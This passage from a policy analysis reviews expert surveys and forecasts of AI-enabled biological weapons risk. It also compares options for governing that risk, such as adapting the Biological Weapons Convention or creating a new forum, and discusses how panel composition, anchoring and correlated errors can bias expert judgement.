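The low score for data controls is weaker evidence against them than it looks because, as Severance and colleagues note, the group hardly discussed private or future data, where controls are more feasible. The participants also called the scenario realistic, but its attackers were well-funded scientists, so the exercise adds little to the debate about novices.

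In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, SIPRI researchers Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) surveyed experts from government, universities, civil society and industry, who rated their concern about three kinds of misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave the top score to political misuse, such as deception and surveillance, and nine of 15 gave it to cyberattacks. Only one of 14 gave it to physical attacks, though nine others scored them at 4. When asked how generative AI had changed physical threats, only three of 11 called it "game-changing".

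This result is weak evidence about chemical and biological weapons, because "physical attacks" also covers drones and bombs. The group was so small that two or three different participants could have changed the pattern. The result is better evidence that experts on AI and security do not automatically rank weapons first.

### Putting numbers on the risk

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by the American Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent. They then re-estimated that chance under each of 13 hypothetical advances in AI, and for some of these the median rose to 1.5 per cent.

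If AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent. They put it at 0.4 per cent if governments also required advanced models to stay closed, developers protected them against jailbreaks, and major economies made DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. These safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). This is the most useful result for an audit because it connects the risk to particular controls. The lower estimate may be too hopeful, since DNA suppliers did badly in the test with a fictitious buyer, and a law alone would not fix poor customer checks.

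Other forecasts describe different events, and the differences are easy to miss when somebody quotes only the percentage.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Estimate | Estimate under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a test |
| 77 forecasters, Parry and colleagues | Accidental or deliberate outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% if a new trial finds that AI makes novices five times as successful |
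| One researcher's model, with 11 reviewers | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% if AI helps many more science graduates make and plan to use a pathogen |
| 272 AI experts, MIT | Catastrophe from cyberattacks, weapons or other mass harm by 2030 | Over 10% | Still over 10% with practical, cost-effective precautions |

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the source of the third row and also puts the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the extra probability of 0.85 per cent gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate of expected deaths depends as much on how bad an epidemic would be as on what AI can do. The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model arrived at similar medians but were very uncertain.

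MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study in which experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. This result is not directly comparable with the other estimates, though it looks far more alarming. A catastrophe in the study could mean $100 billion in damage with no deaths, and the weapons category includes hacking. The study also reports averages, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If nine people say 1 per cent and a tenth says 91 per cent, the average is 10 per cent and the median is 1 per cent.

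There is also reason to doubt the MIT answers as a set. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the implied figure is lower, but people who rate dangers one at a time may still give estimates that together imply a higher overall risk than they would accept.

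A decade without such an epidemic would do little to show which of the smaller estimates is right. If the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent, the chance of such a decade is about 97 per cent. If the risk is five times higher, the chance is still about 86 per cent.

Forecasts of catastrophic biological risk get reused even when nobody can check them. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower estimates of this risk than specialists did. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economics paper, then treated the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for such risks. The paper acknowledges the disagreement and argues, reasonably, that nobody has better estimates. But an official who reads only the final calculation will not see how much it depends on whose forecast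 it uses.

### Amend the existing institutions or build new ones

Experts who agree that AI adds to the danger often disagree about who should deal with it. Some want to keep and adapt existing bodies, while others want a new one designed for AI.

The Harvard Sussex researchers take the first side, arguing that the task may be less to create new frameworks than to adapt and maintain existing ones. Cürük and Ding (2025) make a similar case for the BWC in *The INTENT Framework*, which they entered in the same NTI competition as Borkar and colleagues. They consider the treaty's definition of a weapon broad enough to cover future technology, and want governments to apply it through tiered risk assessments instead of rewriting it.

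Existing bodies also have members, staff and legal powers that a new one would take years to acquire. Some have adapted to new technology before. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), a report on a meeting about weapons-related technologies, points to the World Health Organization's framework for governing human genome editing and its 2022 guidance on responsible life sciences. The OPCW published its working group's report on AI about 15 months after the group began work. Any new treaty would also need agreement from the same governments that cannot agree on how to strengthen the BWC.

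Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies usually notice serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond. Weapons specialists then need to judge whether a new ability matters. Treaty bodies have only states as members, so Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where developers and security experts decide together which abilities need scrutiny or limits. Another reason for such a forum is speed, since BWC review conferences normally take place every five years, while developers release new models every few months.

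The participants in Munich had "a limited appetite" for entirely new regimes, but they thought that the BWC and the World Health Organization lacked the technical expertise and flexibility to deal with AI. They agreed on the need for an official international forum to analyse threats and discuss which abilities should trigger action. These positions are consistent, because a forum can share information without having power over anybody. Hardly anyone in these exercises proposed a new treaty, so the dispute is mostly about whether companies and governments need a new place to talk.

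Both positions rest on predictions that could turn out wrong. The case for amending would be much weaker if BWC members again fail to create a scientific advisory body, or if CWC members reach their 2028 review conference without funding the AI specialists the OPCW says it needs. It would also be weaker if a developer reported a serious new danger and no existing body had the expertise to assess it.

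The case for building a forum would be weaker if companies joined but withheld important test results, or if after two years no developer had delayed or restricted a model because of what it learned there. Supporters would also have to explain why the existing meetings are not enough. NTI already runs an AIxBio Global Forum, and Severance and colleagues recommend more support for it. Specialists who met at Asilomar in California in April 2026 have launched their own continuing process. If every organiser proposes a forum, companies can choose the least demanding one.

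Whether to reform existing institutions or create a forum depends on the task. Bans, inspections and export licences need legal authority, so governments should reform the institutions that have it. A forum could receive early warnings from companies, which no treaty body is well placed to do, but it would be worth having only if those warnings reached national authorities with the power to act.

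### How far to trust a panel

Who is invited to an expert meeting can strongly influence its conclusions. The Munich participants agreed that the developers of biological design tools should take the lead in making them safer. That advice may be right, but most of the people who would have to follow it were absent. Going by the published affiliations, none of the 14 participants worked for a university group that makes such tools or for one of the largest AI companies. Two came from the same DNA synthesis company, and the report cites that industry's voluntary standards as a model.

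Experts' judgements also depend on their field. Boulanin and colleagues observed that AI experts tend to stress what is new about a system, whereas biosecurity experts compare it with earlier technologies and point to other obstacles. Funding influences which subjects get a panel. The same paper cites estimates that philanthropic funders interested in catastrophic AI risk, including Open Philanthropy, spent $110–130 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy also paid for the Munich exercise. This funding may help to explain why most of these exercises concerned biology and why none of the forecasts gives a separate figure for chemical weapons, though it does not make the findings wrong. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, did cover chemical weapons in five workshops, but produced a list of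 research priorities instead of estimates.

People also tend to stay close to the first example or number they meet, which psychologists call anchoring. In Munich nobody favoured waiting to see how the risks developed, which is unsurprising because the participants had just watched news reports of an imaginary pandemic. In Trieste, where the organisers asked about benefits as often as harms, the participants warned against focusing too much on AI. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of anchoring. Organisers could test for it by giving half the participants a story in which a supplier's questions stop the plot early, then comparing the two halves' recommendations.

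Agreement is easily mistaken for accuracy. Experts who read the same papers and attend the same meetings are likely to make the same mistakes. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With an invented but plausible correlation of 0.5, a panel of 14 is worth 1.9 independent experts and a panel of 272 is worth 2.0. Adding more people of the same kind therefore does almost nothing, and adding a few who think differently can help a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's use of superforecasters as a second group is a good precaution for this reason, and their estimates turned out to be similar to the experts'.

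Anonymous feedback can also produce agreement without new knowledge. Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the result of the 2025 laboratory trial along with one another's estimates. The middle half of the first estimates for an outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. When 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, the range was much narrower. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate, 30 had kept it and nine had raised it. Some of the narrowing came from learning from the trial, but some may have come from a wish not to stand out, and the survey cannot separate the two.

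Experts have also predicted AI progress poorly. Most of those in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' own reasoning, the yearly risk should then have been about 1.5 per cent. Yet Parry and colleagues' forecasters, who answered after that result, gave a median of 0.3 per cent for a slightly broader event. The two panels had different members, so the difference does not prove inconsistency. But it suggests that when experts say a new AI capability would make the risk five times higher, auditors should not assume that experts will raise their estimates by that much once AI has the capability.

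Most forecasters made the opposite error about the laboratory trial, expecting AI to help novices more than it did. An auditor therefore cannot correct for expert error by raising every estimate. It is better to trust experts less on how soon a model will pass a test, because developers can run the test, and to be equally careful about what passing it will mean in a laboratory. For every estimate, the audit should record the date and the most advanced model the experts could have known about.

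Secrecy makes expert judgement harder to assess. The Trieste organisers used the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Officials and company staff speak more freely under this rule, but readers cannot tell whether an objection to a control came from someone who would lose money because of it. Some of the best-informed people, such as intelligence officers and staff who have seen unpublished tests of AI models, may be unable to explain their reasons even to other participants.

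Summaries can also make an organiser's conclusions look like those of all the participants. RAND's statement that the BWC is not well suited to the challenges of AI appears in its description of the problem, not among the workshop's findings. More than 100 experts attended the Asilomar meeting, but Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) make clear in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference's secretariat adopted the principles on the basis of the experts' discussions. Severance and colleagues warn that their recommendations do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. Organisers could solve much of this problem by publishing each participant's answers anonymously, with their field and type of employer, so that readers could see who agreed with what.
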